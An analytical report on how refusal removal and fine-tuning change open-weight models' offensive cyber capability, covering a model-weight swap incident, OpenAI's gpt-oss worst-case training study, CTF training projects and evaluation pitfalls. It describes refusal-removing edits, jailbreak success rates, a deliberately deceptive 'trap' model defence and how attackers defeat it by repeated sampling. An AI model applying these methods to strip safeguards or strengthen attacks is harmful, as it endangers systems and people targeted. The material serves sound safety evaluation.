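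For cyber tasks, the fall in refusals may matter less than the table suggests. The original GLM-5.3 never refused to prove a flaw or build an exploit in *CyberDualEval*, so the edit would have had no refusals to remove on tasks like those. The fall matters more for requests that openly describe a crime. Kumari describes an example published by Anthropic in which the copy recognised the risks of a harmful instruction and followed it anyway, which fits the idea that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques, some of which leave the weights unchanged, got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests.

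Anthropic competes with Z.AI. Vonk points out that the findings suit a company that keeps its own weights private, and that Anthropic ends its post by asking governments to test GLM-5.3's successors. Anthropic's interest in the result is a reason to want a second measurement, though not to dismiss the first. Kumari reports that Anthropic considers its results broadly in line with CAISI's, but this agreement concerns how capable GLM-5.3 is, not how much of that capability survives the edit. The evidence on the latter comes from Anthropic's own edit and tests. Someone without a stake in the answer could learn a lot by running ExploitBench on the original and edited models, with the same scaffold and enough attempts to detect a loss of about a tenth.

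### A swapped model and two unchanged scores

In November 2026 an intruder replaced a copy of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash that Prime Intellect was running for customers, according to the company's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026*. The replacement was a publicly available version of the model without refusals, and it answered all customer requests sent to that copy for about 53 hours. The intruder left the surrounding software and settings as they were, so only the weights changed. This made the incident close to a controlled comparison, though an accidental one.

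The company later tested the modified weights. Refusals fell from 98 of 100 prompts to one on JailbreakBench, from 304 of 313 to two on StrongREJECT, and from 198 of 240 to none on HarmBench. Prime Intellect also ran two tests of ability, GPQA Diamond and τ-bench. It states that the modification did not affect the results, but gives no scores for either test.

GPQA Diamond has 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. In τ-bench, a model plays a customer-service agent that must follow a business's rules and use its software. Both tests suited a company whose customers wanted to know whether they had received bad answers to ordinary requests. They are weak evidence about hacking, partly because neither involves breaking into computer systems.

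If a model answers 85% of 198 questions correctly, the margin of error is about plus or minus five points. A model described as "unaffected" could therefore have lost two or three points, and readers can't tell whether it did without seeing the scores.

The tests' subject matter is a bigger problem. If the damage depends on overlap with refusal, it should be worst on prompts that resemble the ones a model learns to refuse. Graduate physics and airline bookings have little in common with those prompts. The same is true of MMLU questions, and MMLU scores hardly changed in models whose TruthfulQA scores fell. τ-bench does require a model to take several steps in a row and use tools, so its result makes it less likely that the edit damaged those general skills.

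Attacks also tend to take more steps than a typical test of this sort, and small losses compound. If a task has 32 steps, as AISI's simulated corporate network does, and the model must succeed at every step with one try at each, a model with a 98% success rate per step finishes the task 52% of the time. At 96%, it finishes 27% of the time. A loss of two points, which might be too small to detect on GPQA Diamond, would cut completed attacks almost in half. Real agents can retry a failed step, which reduces the effect, but only if they detect the failure.

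An added cyber benchmark would reveal damage from the edit only if the original model could pass some of it. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 0% in Anthropic's tests of taking control of programs. An edited copy can't score lower, so those tests would not reveal even severe damage. A useful test for this model would be one that the original passes about half the time.

The refusal counts don't carry over to cyber tasks either. Like GLM-5.3, the original DeepSeek V4.1 Flash refused nearly everything in JailbreakBench but hardly anything in *CyberDualEval*.

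### Models that mislead once their refusals are gone

The side effects of removing refusals have so far been accidental, but Russinovich, of Microsoft, proposes creating one deliberately. Before release, a developer would train a model to behave normally until someone removes its refusals, and then to give fluent but partly false answers to dangerous requests. Each false answer would keep the form and most of the content of a real one but get a critical element wrong. This is meant to make the modified model untrustworthy, since a user who can't tell which answers are wrong can't safely act on any of them.

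During training, the developer simulates the edit and rewards the model for misleading answers while the simulation is active. Separate training objectives keep the model's refusals and harmless behaviour close to the original's when the simulation is off. Russinovich first tested whether this could work using a harmless stand-in, by teaching the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen3-14B to produce a marker phrase in response to certain prompts. The model trained under a simulated edit produced the phrase in 0.55% of its responses before a real edit and 99.98% after. A second model, which learned the phrase through ordinary training, produced it in 78.31% of its responses before the edit and 0.14% after.

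The second model had learned to produce a marker phrase in the usual way, with no intention that an edit should affect it, and the edit removed this behaviour almost entirely. Producing a marker phrase is much simpler than a skill such as exploit writing, and the model had learned it specifically for prompts that trigger it. The result still deserves as much attention as the first model's, because a refusal-removing edit destroyed something other than refusals.

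The main experiment covered eight models from five families and used requests about chemical and biological hazards. All except Qwen3.5-9B met criteria that Russinovich had fixed in advance. After refusals were removed from those seven models, 51% to 90% of their answers to new dangerous requests contained a flaw judged fatal, meaning that the procedure would fail. That was 27 to 84 percentage points more than in edited models without the defence.

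These ranges also show that a model without the defence can give useless answers to dangerous questions after its refusals are removed. In the model with the smallest difference, at least 51% of the defended answers had a fatal flaw, so at least 24% of the undefended ones must have had one too. A test that counts every non-refusal as a success would have missed these flaws.

An attacker can get around the defence by asking repeatedly. If the errors vary between answers, the correct version of each element may be the most common. With 64 answers per request, this method reconstructed a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of the tested prompts on Qwen3-14B, and for considerably more on some other models. If the attacker could check each element perfectly, the same 64 answers would raise the Qwen3-14B figure to 41.7%.

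That last figure is the most relevant one for cyber tasks, which Russinovich did not test. Discovering a false step in a chemical procedure may take weeks and use up materials, but an attacker can usually discover one in an exploit within seconds by running the code on a test machine. An AI agent can run this test itself and try again, as it does in capture-the-flag tasks. Deception might still work where testing is difficult, for example if the model gives bad advice about avoiding detection on a live network, but nobody has tested that either.

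The defence also does nothing about requests that get past the unedited model's refusals, since that model is supposed to behave normally. It works only for a model's first release, because an attacker can edit a clean version that is already public. It therefore comes too late for GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. A developer who ships it also has to be sure that the false answers are not dangerous in some new way, and Russinovich says his experiments do not provide enough control for that.

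The proposal would make modified models harder to evaluate. Because the training tries to keep harmless abilities intact, a defended model could pass the same checks that Prime Intellect ran, with hardly any refusals and normal scores on science and customer service, while getting most dangerous questions wrong. When a model refuses everything, testers often remove its refusals to find out what the original can do. If the developer has trained the model to fail after that edit, testers will underestimate the original, especially on the tasks that worry them most.

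## Fine-tuning models on cyber tasks

Removing a model's refusals leaves its ability roughly unchanged, so making it more skilled requires further training. Published results of such training range from no detectable gain to more than three times as many exploitation tasks solved. Much of this variation comes from how skilled the model was before training and how testers counted a success.

### How further training adds and removes ability

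One way to fine-tune a model is to train it on records of successful attempts at a task. Training adjusts the weights so that the model becomes more likely to produce similar steps. If the records come from a stronger model or a human expert, the model can learn a method it would never have found alone. But it may also learn to imitate the form of a good solution without the reasoning behind it.

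The other main way is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and a program checks the results. Training then makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely. CTFs suit this method because a submitted flag is either right or wrong.

Reinforcement learning needs some successes to learn from. If a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With 16 attempts, this is 97% for a task the model solves 20% of the time, 15% for one it solves 1% of the time, and zero for one it can never solve. Practice on easier tasks may still help with harder ones, but the most direct effect of training is that the model regularly solves tasks it used to solve only occasionally.

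Either kind of training can also remove ability, which researchers call forgetting. A model's skills share weights, so training on one kind of task can change weights used for others. A narrowly trained model may stop following instructions that differ from those in its training data. Training can also raise a score without adding much skill if the model mainly learns the format of the test, such as how to write commands for a particular scaffold. The model then improves little outside that scaffold.

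### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues ran their experiments on gpt-oss before its release because OpenAI could not recall the weights afterwards. They wanted to know whether an attacker could train gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, to "High" capability in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal rules on dangerous capabilities, rates a capability "High" if it would significantly increase existing risks of severe harm.

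The training had two parts. The first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to 0% while preserving its scores on general tests such as GPQA. The second rewarded it for solving CTFs with a command line and a web browser. The researchers also tested a version trained only on the first part, to separate the two effects.

The original gpt-oss attempted every task in the cyber tests, so training it not to refuse could not raise its score by making it attempt more of them. Any change in its score had to come from a change in ability. In biology, the original model scored zero on one set of free-response questions because it refused to answer them, so part of the improvement after training came from answering questions it had previously refused.

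In biology, the researchers compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. In cybersecurity, they compared it only with o3, a closed OpenAI model that refused 0.7% of the time and that the company had judged to be well below High. The cyber results can therefore show whether the trained model stayed under a level OpenAI already considered acceptable, but not what it would have added to the open-weight models attackers could already download.

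The results, from Wallace and colleagues and from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), were these:

| Test | Original gpt-oss-120b | After cyber training | Position relative to o3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High-school CTFs | did well | no score, used in training | no gpt-oss version ahead |
| College CTFs | second to o3 | no score, used in training | o3 ahead |
| Professional CTFs | slightly below the trained version | small gain, within the margin of error | trained version 3 points behind |
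| Five cyber ranges, no help | 0% | 0% | o3 also 0% |

Only the professional CTFs and the cyber ranges are a fair test of the training, since the model had practised on tasks from the two easier levels. On the professional CTFs, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. The three-point gap to o3 is probably too small as well, since the researchers warn that some of their margins of error are several points wide. The evidence that training did not take gpt-oss past o3 is therefore stronger than the evidence that it left the model clearly behind.

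Four of the cyber ranges were easy and one was of medium difficulty. The testers ran each range 30 times, and no model completed one unaided. A model that fails all 30 runs of a range could still have a true success rate as high as about 10% on it. The paper implies that models had some successes when given a rough plan of the attack, but the model card states that no model solved any range even with hints.

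### Training compared with extra attempts

A CTF task counts as solved if at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. The testers estimated the probability of this by running each task 16 times. If only one run finds the flag, a random selection of 12 has a 75% chance of including that run, so the task scores 0.75. With four successful runs, it scores almost 1.

A score of this kind reflects persistence much more than reliability. If training raised a model's success on a task from 4 runs in 16 to 12 in 16, an attacker would succeed three times as often on the first try, but the score would hardly change. Reinforcement learning is especially good at producing this kind of improvement. The small gain on professional CTFs therefore suggests that training enabled the model to solve few new tasks, but the model may have become more reliable on tasks it could already sometimes solve.

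Wallace and colleagues also asked how far an attacker could get by simply trying again. They fitted this curve to the professional CTF scores:

share solved after k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the success rate of a single attempt, and α describes how much each further attempt adds. If α is 1, the attempts are independent, and a model with a 5% success rate would need only 27 attempts to reach 75%. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367. If its attempts were independent, its single-attempt success rate would be about 0.4%, so it is more likely that repeated attempts at a hard task tend to fail in the same way.

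A well-funded attacker who uses their own machines to search open-source code for flaws may be able to make hundreds of attempts. On a live network, each failure risks discovery, so the researchers expect the need for so many attempts to deter intruders who must stay unseen.

OpenAI tried two other ways to improve gpt-oss's results. In one, the model proposed several next steps and chose among them. In the other, OpenAI trained it on successful attempts by a stronger in-house model, a forerunner of o3. Neither method added more than four percentage points or brought gpt-oss up to o3's level.

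### Why the training added so little

Most of the remaining failures were what Wallace and colleagues call failures of general agentic capability, meaning the ability to carry out a long task with tools, and had little to do with computer security. The trained model wasted time on slow commands, misjudged how long its tools would run, made errors using them, and gave up on promising approaches too early. In the cyber ranges, it also made poor use of the hints. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively for this capability before the experiment, so Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that further training on CTFs changed little.

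Web browsing, which had helped in biology, hardly helped here. The trained model did not try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing found information that advanced the task in only 4%.

The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by, for example, giving the same cyber training to a model with weaker general skills. They also name limits in their work that could explain part of the result. Their 264 training tasks covered cryptography well but included no undiscovered flaws in real software, and their scaffold was simple. An attacker with better tasks or a better scaffold might have gained more. But few attackers could match the researchers' access to OpenAI's own training methods and a computing budget in the millions of dollars.

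The nonprofit evaluator METR reviewed the method before the release. OpenAI limited the review to suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR (2025) made 17. OpenAI counts nine as adopted, while METR counts eight, including only two of its six requests for additional tests. OpenAI's changes included better reporting of which failures came from refusal and which from lack of ability.

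METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for rating a capability High. OpenAI told METR that it had set thresholds for biology in advance but did not share them. OpenAI reports that its Safety Advisory Group found the trained model below High in both fields, but outsiders cannot check this against a published threshold. The comparison with o3 is easier to assess because it uses scores from the same tests.

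METR also notes that its review did not cover attackers with greater resources than OpenAI had assumed. In one of its examples, a start-up retrains an open-weight model at great expense for a legitimate purpose and publishes the result. An attacker could then start from the improved model without paying for the training.

### Larger gains in smaller models

Researchers at Monash University and Amazon got much clearer gains from smaller models. In *Cyber-Zero* (2025), Zhuo, Wang and colleagues trained open-weight models on 9,464 simulated records of solved CTFs. In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025), the same team used only 486 records, all from runs in working CTF environments. Both projects tested the models on the same 323 tasks (91 at high-school, 192 at university and 40 at professional level). The table shows results for the Qwen3 family as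 numbers of tasks, converted from the published percentages.

| Qwen3 model | Solved before training | After Cyber-Zero training | After CTF-Dojo training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8B | 43 (13.3%) | 75 (23.2%) | 61 (18.9%) |
| 14B | 65 (20.1%) | 94 (29.1%) | 83 (25.7%) |
| 32B | 71 (22.0%) | 108 (33.4%) | 103 (31.9%) |

Every model improved, and the improvement on the whole set of tasks is too large to be due to chance. Most of it came on the easier tasks. Of the 37 additional tasks that the 32B model solved after Cyber-Zero training, 15 were at high-school level, 17 at university level and five at professional level. The gain of five on the 40 professional tasks could be due to chance, and the trained model still failed 33 of them.

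Extra attempts don't explain these gains. Zhuo and colleagues also ran the 14B model on the university-level tasks with some randomness in its answers, and the trained version solved more tasks than the original at every number of attempts from one to five. With one attempt, it solved 7.7% of the tasks, compared with 2.0% for the original. With two, it solved 9.6%, compared with 3.0%.

These results conflict with OpenAI's less than they appear to. The main scores here count one attempt per task, so they reflect gains in reliability that a best-of-12 score largely hides. The Qwen3 models also started from a low level and had more to learn about working through a long task. OpenAI found no benefit from training gpt-oss on records of another model's successes, but gpt-oss had already learned much of what it could have learned from them.

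Fine-tuning also probably helps an attacker less than the gain in ability suggests. Both projects took their training records from larger open-weight models. The best of these, DeepSeek-V3-0324, solved 30.3% of the test tasks without any cyber training. The fine-tuned 32B model roughly matched this larger model, which anyone could already download. The 32B model was cheaper to run, which matters to an attacker with modest hardware, but an attacker who could run the larger model would have gained little.

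### When specialisation removes ability

*Cyber-Zero* also shows a clear loss of ability in two models that another team had fine-tuned for software engineering. The 7B version solved none of the 323 tasks, while a close relative without that training solved 10.8%. The 32B version solved 12.7%, and its relative solved 23.2%. Zhuo and colleagues read the 7B model's output and found that the model failed to follow basic instructions, which they attribute to severe overfitting to its earlier training.

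Cyber training raised the specialised 7B model's score from 0% to 16.7%, the largest gain in the study. The same training raised a related model's score by only 6.0 points, but to almost the same level, 16.8%. Before this training, the specialised model probably still had much of its underlying ability but had lost the means to use it in an unfamiliar scaffold. Comparing only the gains would make the training look nearly three times as effective for the specialised model as for the related one.

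The records in *Cyber-Zero* follow the format of the scaffold in which the researchers later tested the models, so part of the other gains could come from learning to operate that scaffold. Testing the original and trained models in a different scaffold would show how much, but neither project reports such a test.

Training a model on security knowledge is even less like training it to attack. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) presents CyberPal 2.0, a family of fine-tuned models with 4 to 20 billion parameters. The 20B model came first on a test of tracing reported vulnerabilities to the type of weakness behind them, and second on multiple-choice questions about cyber threats. On the multiple-choice test, even the 4B model outperformed much larger general models such as DeepSeek-V3. Both tests cover skills that are useful to a security analyst, but neither requires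 a model to break into a system.

### A large gain on defensive questions

*Ablating Safety* (Isaac and Gervais, 2026) compared refusal removal with task training on three small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The 60 test prompts included 30 defensive security tasks, 20 tests of general ability, and 10 misuse requests that a model should refuse. An automatic scorer rated each security answer from 0 to 1 by comparing it with a list of expected points.

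To remove refusals, they used projection, which suppresses the refusal pattern while the model is running. The weights stay the same, so this is not a lasting modification, but it acts on the same pattern as a refusal-removing edit. They also suppressed a random pattern as a control. The averages over the three models were as follows:

| Version | Security score | Security tasks refused | Misuse requests answered |
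| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.46 | 17% | 10% |
| Random pattern suppressed | 0.47 | 11% | 10% |
| Refusal pattern suppressed | 0.50 | 11% | 47% |
| Trained on harmless general tasks | 0.50 | 14% | 30% |
| Trained on defensive security tasks | 0.87 | 0% | 13% |

If refused tasks score zero, the original models averaged about 0.55 on the tasks they attempted. On that assumption, about 0.09 of the rise from 0.46 to 0.87 came from greater willingness to attempt tasks and about 0.32 from greater ability. Projection made the models far more willing to answer misuse requests, but it raised their security score by only 0.04, as much as training on harmless general tasks did.

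Even the direction of the projection effect is uncertain. In a pilot that used 26 of the prompts, projection lowered the security score for all three models, for example from 0.61 to 0.53 for the 3B model. In the full experiment, it raised the 3B model's score from 0.39 to 0.54. Because the result depends this much on the choice of prompts, a change of 0.04 in the average is weak evidence of an effect.

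The score of 0.87 shows a much bigger effect, but it probably exaggerates the gain in skill. The training examples were separate from the test prompts but covered the same kind of work, so the models could have learned what sort of answer scored well. Isaac and Gervais also ran four repair tasks in which a program checked whether the repaired code worked. The original model passed one and the trained version passed two. A version modified with a more elaborate form of projection, which had scored only 0.51 on the security prompts, also passed two. Four tasks are too few to rank the methods, but the results show no sign of the large advantage that the trained version had on the security prompts.

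The experiment did not measure an offensive gain. Its 30 security prompts asked the models to classify vulnerabilities, analyse software patches and repair faulty code, and Isaac and Gervais deliberately excluded live targets, malware and binary exploitation. The largest model had 3 billion parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of the leading open-weight models, and had much more room than they do to improve on basic security questions. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that training on a task can improve performance on that task far more than removing refusals can.

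### From GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3

Developers can put far more effort into training than most people who modify their models. Z.AI's two mid-2026 releases, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, give some idea of what that effort can add. According to the company's model card, *GLM-5.3*, both models share the same base model, and all of the newer model's gains come from post-training, which turns a base model that predicts text into one that follows instructions and carries out tasks. KrASIA reports that Z.AI's co-founder Tang Jie also credited post-training on the same base of 743 billion parameters.

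The comparison rules out a new or larger base model as the cause of the improvement. However, Z.AI does not say whether it started from the released GLM-5.2 or from the shared base, so this may not be an example of fine-tuning a finished model. The base also contributes a great deal. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on the model family, describes a base model trained on 27 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), with early emphasis on code and reasoning. Post-training may have brought out abilities that this earlier training made possible.

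The model card gives these scores for the two models:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CyberGym, reproducing known flaws | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| ExploitBench, with partial credit | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| ExploitGym, two-hour limit | 29 of 869 | 105 of 869 |
| ExploitGym, six-hour limit | 39 of 869 | 130 of 869 |
| DeepSWE, software engineering | 46.2% | 66.9% |
| AutomationBench, automation | 26.2% | 48.2% |
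| Humanity's Last Exam with tools, many subjects | 54.7% | 62.5% |

The largest gains were in building exploits. On ExploitGym, an exploit-development benchmark, GLM-5.3 solved more than three times as many tasks as GLM-5.2 under both the two-hour and six-hour limits. With two hours, GLM-5.3 solved 76 more tasks than GLM-5.2, while extending the limit to six hours helped GLM-5.2 solve only ten more.

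The ExploitBench result calls for more caution, because Z.AI combined the steps the model reached across three runs and gave partial credit. Most of the doubling from GLM-5.2's score could come from attempts that got further before they failed.

Cyber training was only one of the changes Z.AI made to GLM-5.3. news.baeke.info (2026), a news digest, reports that Z.AI added training data on finding vulnerabilities and that the model's cyber ability then grew faster than the company had expected. But Z.AI also trained the model on programming and long tasks, and its scores rose on tests of both. SiliconANGLE describes a largely automated process in which a separate AI agent checked that each challenge had a solution before GLM-5.3 received it. Z.AI has not published a version with the general training but without the vulnerability data, so it is impossible to tell from the scores how much the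 cyber data contributed.

Either the cyber data or better general skills could have produced the exceptional growth in exploit-building. If an exploit takes ten steps that must all succeed, raising the model's success rate per step from 71% to 81% raises its rate for the whole exploit from about 3% to 12%, almost exactly the change on ExploitGym at two hours. That moderate improvement per step could come from knowing more about exploits or from making fewer mistakes with tools.

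The test conditions may also have favoured GLM-5.3. The model card describes in detail how Z.AI tested the new model on the cyber benchmarks but not how it obtained the scores for GLM-5.2. On ExploitGym, how much work a model can do within the two-hour limit depends on how fast it produces text. Z.AI states the speed it assumed for GLM-5.3 but not for GLM-5.2. Such differences could explain some of the threefold gain but are unlikely to explain all of it.

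Some evidence suggests that the new skill extends beyond benchmarks. According to the same digest, Z.AI reports that GLM-5.3 and security teams in China found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, a count that experts reviewed. This shows that the newer model is useful for finding real flaws, but without a similar exercise for GLM-5.2, it doesn't show that the additional training made the model useful.

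The developer's training also changes what an attacker can do with an unmodified model. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.AI planned to hold back the weights for two weeks to complete safety evaluations and strengthen the model's security. Once Z.AI had released the weights, anyone able to run the model benefited from that training, including people who could not have afforded to do it themselves.

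### What the gpt-oss result can say in late 2026

The OpenAI study is still the most thorough published attempt to find out how dangerous cyber training could make a particular open-weight model. Wallace and colleagues worded the conclusion slightly differently when they presented the study at a machine-learning conference in 2026. In the original abstract, they wrote that the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss, while in the later one they wrote that the net new harm from releasing it is limited.

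This conclusion concerns gpt-oss and the attackers of 2025. People can still train gpt-oss with methods, data and scaffolds that did not exist when the researchers tested it, so their result is stronger evidence of what a strong team could achieve then than of what someone could achieve now. Even so, a much better gpt-oss would matter less today, because attackers have stronger open-weight models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 performed on par with leading US models in two security evaluations, one on investigating incidents and one on finding vulnerabilities.

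The comparison with o3 is now the most outdated. In 2025, scoring below o3 meant scoring below a model that could not complete even an easy cyber range. The blog monkfrom.earth, relaying AISI's figures, reports that two closed models have completed AISI's 32-step corporate network, GPT-5.5 in two of ten attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in three. The open-weight Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten. AISI's range differs from OpenAI's, so the scores are not directly comparable, but it is no longer safe to assume that an open-weight model will fail to complete such a test.

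Why the gain was small may matter more today than how small it was. If gpt-oss failed mainly because it managed long tasks badly, a newer model that manages them well might benefit more from cyber training, since more of its remaining failures would come from a lack of security knowledge. But developers may already have included so much cyber training that an outsider can add little. GLM-5.3 is consistent with both possibilities. Its developer got large gains from post-training in 2026, but the released weights already included some of what an attacker might have tried to add.

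To tell which is right, someone would have to repeat OpenAI's experiment on a model such as GLM-5.3 and score both single attempts and the best of many. They would also have to give another copy of the model the same amount of extra training on ordinary programming, to show whether the cyber tasks themselves made the difference.

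## How the test set-up changes the measured effect

If someone repeated OpenAI's experiment on GLM-5.3, the result would depend on the test set-up as well as the training. The testers would have to choose a scaffold, a number of attempts, a token budget, a numerical precision for the weights and a scoring rule, and any of these choices can change a score by more than many modifications do.

Write f(M, s) for the score of model M in set-up s. If a tester runs the original model M in set-up s and the modified model M′ in a different set-up s′, the difference between the scores is:

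f(M′, s′) − f(M, s) = [f(M′, s) − f(M, s)] + [f(M′, s′) − f(M′, s)]

The left bracket is the effect of the modification in set-up s. The right bracket is what the modified model gains from the change of set-up, and it is zero if the tester uses the same set-up for both models. Even then, the effect of the modification may be large in one set-up and small in another.

### Scaffolds and unequal tuning

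Tencent (2026) reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.1 solved 84.0% of the tasks in CyberGym, where a model must crash a program through a known flaw. Tencent ran the model in its own scaffold, which divides the work between a managing agent and subordinate agents and gives them security tools and written procedures. Z.AI had published a score of 68.7% for the same model in Claude Code, a general programming scaffold. If Tencent had also removed the model's refusals and compared its score with Z.AI's, an edit that had no effect would have appeared to add about 15 points, and an edit that lowered the score by ten points would have appeared to add about five.

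This mistake is easy to make. Someone who modifies a model may spend weeks getting the new version to work well and then take the original model's score from the developer's model card.

A good scaffold can also hide a difference between models. The security company NSFOCUS ran two generations of GLM in its own scaffold on the 1,507 CyberGym tasks. GLM-5.2 solved 93.6% and GLM-5.3 solved 95.0%, a difference of 21 tasks. Z.AI's figures for the same two models are 77.2% and 84.5%, a difference of about 110 tasks. The difference is smaller in NSFOCUS's tests partly because the older model already solved so many tasks that there was little room for improvement. The two sets of results are closer when measured by failures, with the newer model failing on about a third fewer tasks in Z.AI's tests and about a fifth fewer in NSFOCUS's. The scaffold may also supply some of the planning that GLM-5.3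 learned in its additional training. Tencent and NSFOCUS were both reporting on their own systems and had a strong incentive to tune them to this benchmark, so their scores are better evidence of what tuning can achieve than of how the models perform elsewhere.

Using the same scaffold for both models can also be unfair, because the modified model may have learned that scaffold's format in training, as Zhuo and colleagues' models may have. A careful tester would run both models in several scaffolds.

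### One attempt or many

The number of attempts allowed per task can determine whether a modification appears to raise or lower a model's capability. Suppose the original model has a 30% chance of solving each of ten tasks on any attempt. The modified version has an 80% chance on five of them and can no longer solve the other five. With one attempt per task, the modified model solves more tasks on average, 4.0 to 3.0. With two attempts, the original leads by 5.1 to 4.8, and with ten it leads by 9.7 to 5.0.

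Fine-tuning can lower a model's score when it is allowed many attempts, because it makes those attempts more alike. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, trained a model on its own successful CTF attempts. The version they trained longest did well on the practice tasks with a single attempt, but its solutions varied less, and its scores with many attempts fell on both the practice tasks and new ones.

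Average scores also don't show whether two models solve different tasks. In *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities*, Lebovic (2026) tested open-weight models on ten scenarios that required them to find and exploit a weakness in an application. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than GLM 5.1 overall, but it approached the scenarios differently. When Lebovic took the better of the two models' results on each scenario, the pair matched Claude Opus 4.7, a leading closed model at the time.

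Taking the better of two results always helps a little, even if both come from the same model, and it doubled the token budget. Lebovic defends this on cost, since a full round cost $3.57 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and $129.24 with Opus 4.7. That is a fair argument about what an attacker can afford, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the models' different strengths. Measuring that would require comparing the pair with two rounds of GLM 5.1.

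The same reasoning applies to a modified model, because anyone who has the modified copy can usually get the original too. If the original solves five of ten tasks and the modified copy solves four, the two together could solve anything from five to nine. A report that gave only the averages would make the modification look like a loss, even if the modified copy solved four tasks that the original could not. Publishing the results for each task would show how many the two solve together.

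### Token and time budgets

AISI's July 2026 study of open-weight models shows that the measured gap between an open-weight model and the best closed models can depend on the test. AISI used 70 narrow tasks, each testing a specific skill, and allowed five attempts of up to 2.5 million tokens per task. On these tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months before it. This held at all four difficulty levels, though only eight tasks were at expert level. On the 32-step corporate network range, with ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months before it. AISI treats the range result as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks.

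The small budget does not seem to explain the four-month figure. When AISI raised the limit to 50 million tokens and used its full set of 96 tasks, GLM-5.2 still matched the same closed models. On the range, however, a smaller budget would have made GLM-5.2 look as good as Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until it stalled at step 11.

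Token budgets matter more for recent models. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that the best models complete cyber tasks that would take a human about two hours 80% of the time when given 2.5 million tokens per task. With 50 million tokens, they reach the same success rate on tasks that would take a human about 14 hours. No model completed the 32-step range with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from earlier work with the security company Irregular, reports that models solved about 8% of its tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI could not say exactly how much of the improvement came from the models rather than the scaffold, which condensed earlier work so that a model could keep going.

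A small token budget could therefore hide damage from an edit that removes refusals. If the edit made a model more likely to lose track of a long task, a test that stopped after 2.5 million tokens might end before this affected the result. A budget can also make a model seem less capable when it has only become wordier. Suppose a model needs 200 steps of 10,000 tokens each to solve a task, or two million tokens in all. If fine-tuning makes it write 30% more at each step, it needs 2.6 million tokens and fails under a 2.5-million limit.

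Time limits have a similar effect. CyberGym's own software stops a run after an hour, but Z.AI set no time limit when it tested GLM-5.3 on the same benchmark.

Equal token budgets suit a comparison between a model and its own modified copy, since both cost the same per token to run. They are less suitable when an attacker is choosing between different models, because the models' costs can differ widely. AISI estimates that, at the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the range costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so one Opus run costs about as much as 71 DeepSeek runs.

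AISI says it probably underestimates open-weight models slightly. That may be right for its own tasks, but the size of the underestimate depends on how much effort an attacker would make. On CyberGym, GLM-5.2 scored 16 points higher in NSFOCUS's scaffold than in Z.AI's tests. Similar effort might have helped the closed models too, so this difference is stronger evidence about the open-weight models' absolute scores than about the gap of four to seven months between open-weight and closed models.

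### Is training the best use of an attacker's budget?

Wei and colleagues studied what an attacker could gain from different uses of a small, fixed computing budget of eight hours on one high-end graphics processor, worth less than $36. They tested Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model from 2024, on high-school CTFs, with 54 tasks for practice and 36 for the final test. The unmodified model succeeded in 58% of single attempts at the test tasks, with up to 20 rounds of interaction per attempt.

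They compared five ways to improve on this, only one of which changes the weights:

| Method | Changes the weights? | What the budget allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More attempts | No | Up to 33 attempts per task |
| Longer attempts | No | Single-attempt gains stopped at 40 rounds, after 2.5 hours |
| Rewriting the prompt after each failure | No | Up to 15 rewrites per task |
| Redesigning the agent's workflow | No | A few redesigns, at about two hours each |
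| Self-training on successful attempts | Yes | One round of training, then up to three attempts |

Rewriting the prompt worked best. The model read the record of its last failure and wrote itself new advice before trying again, which made its search more efficient than plain repetition. The largest gain was more than 40% over the baseline, which implies a score of at least 81%.

Self-training also worked. Although the researchers had only 33 successful practice runs to train on, the version with the shorter training beat the original on the test tasks at every number of attempts. But collecting the runs, training and testing took 7.1 of the eight hours, so an attacker with this budget would have done better not to change the weights.

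This ranking depends on how Wei and colleagues counted the hours. About six of the 7.1 hours went on training, which an attacker does once, whereas prompts have to be rewritten for every new target. With 36 tasks, training takes up most of the budget, but an attacker with thousands of targets could spread those hours over all of them. The practice and test tasks also came from the same competition, which favours training, and the experiment doesn't show whether the skill would carry over to different targets.

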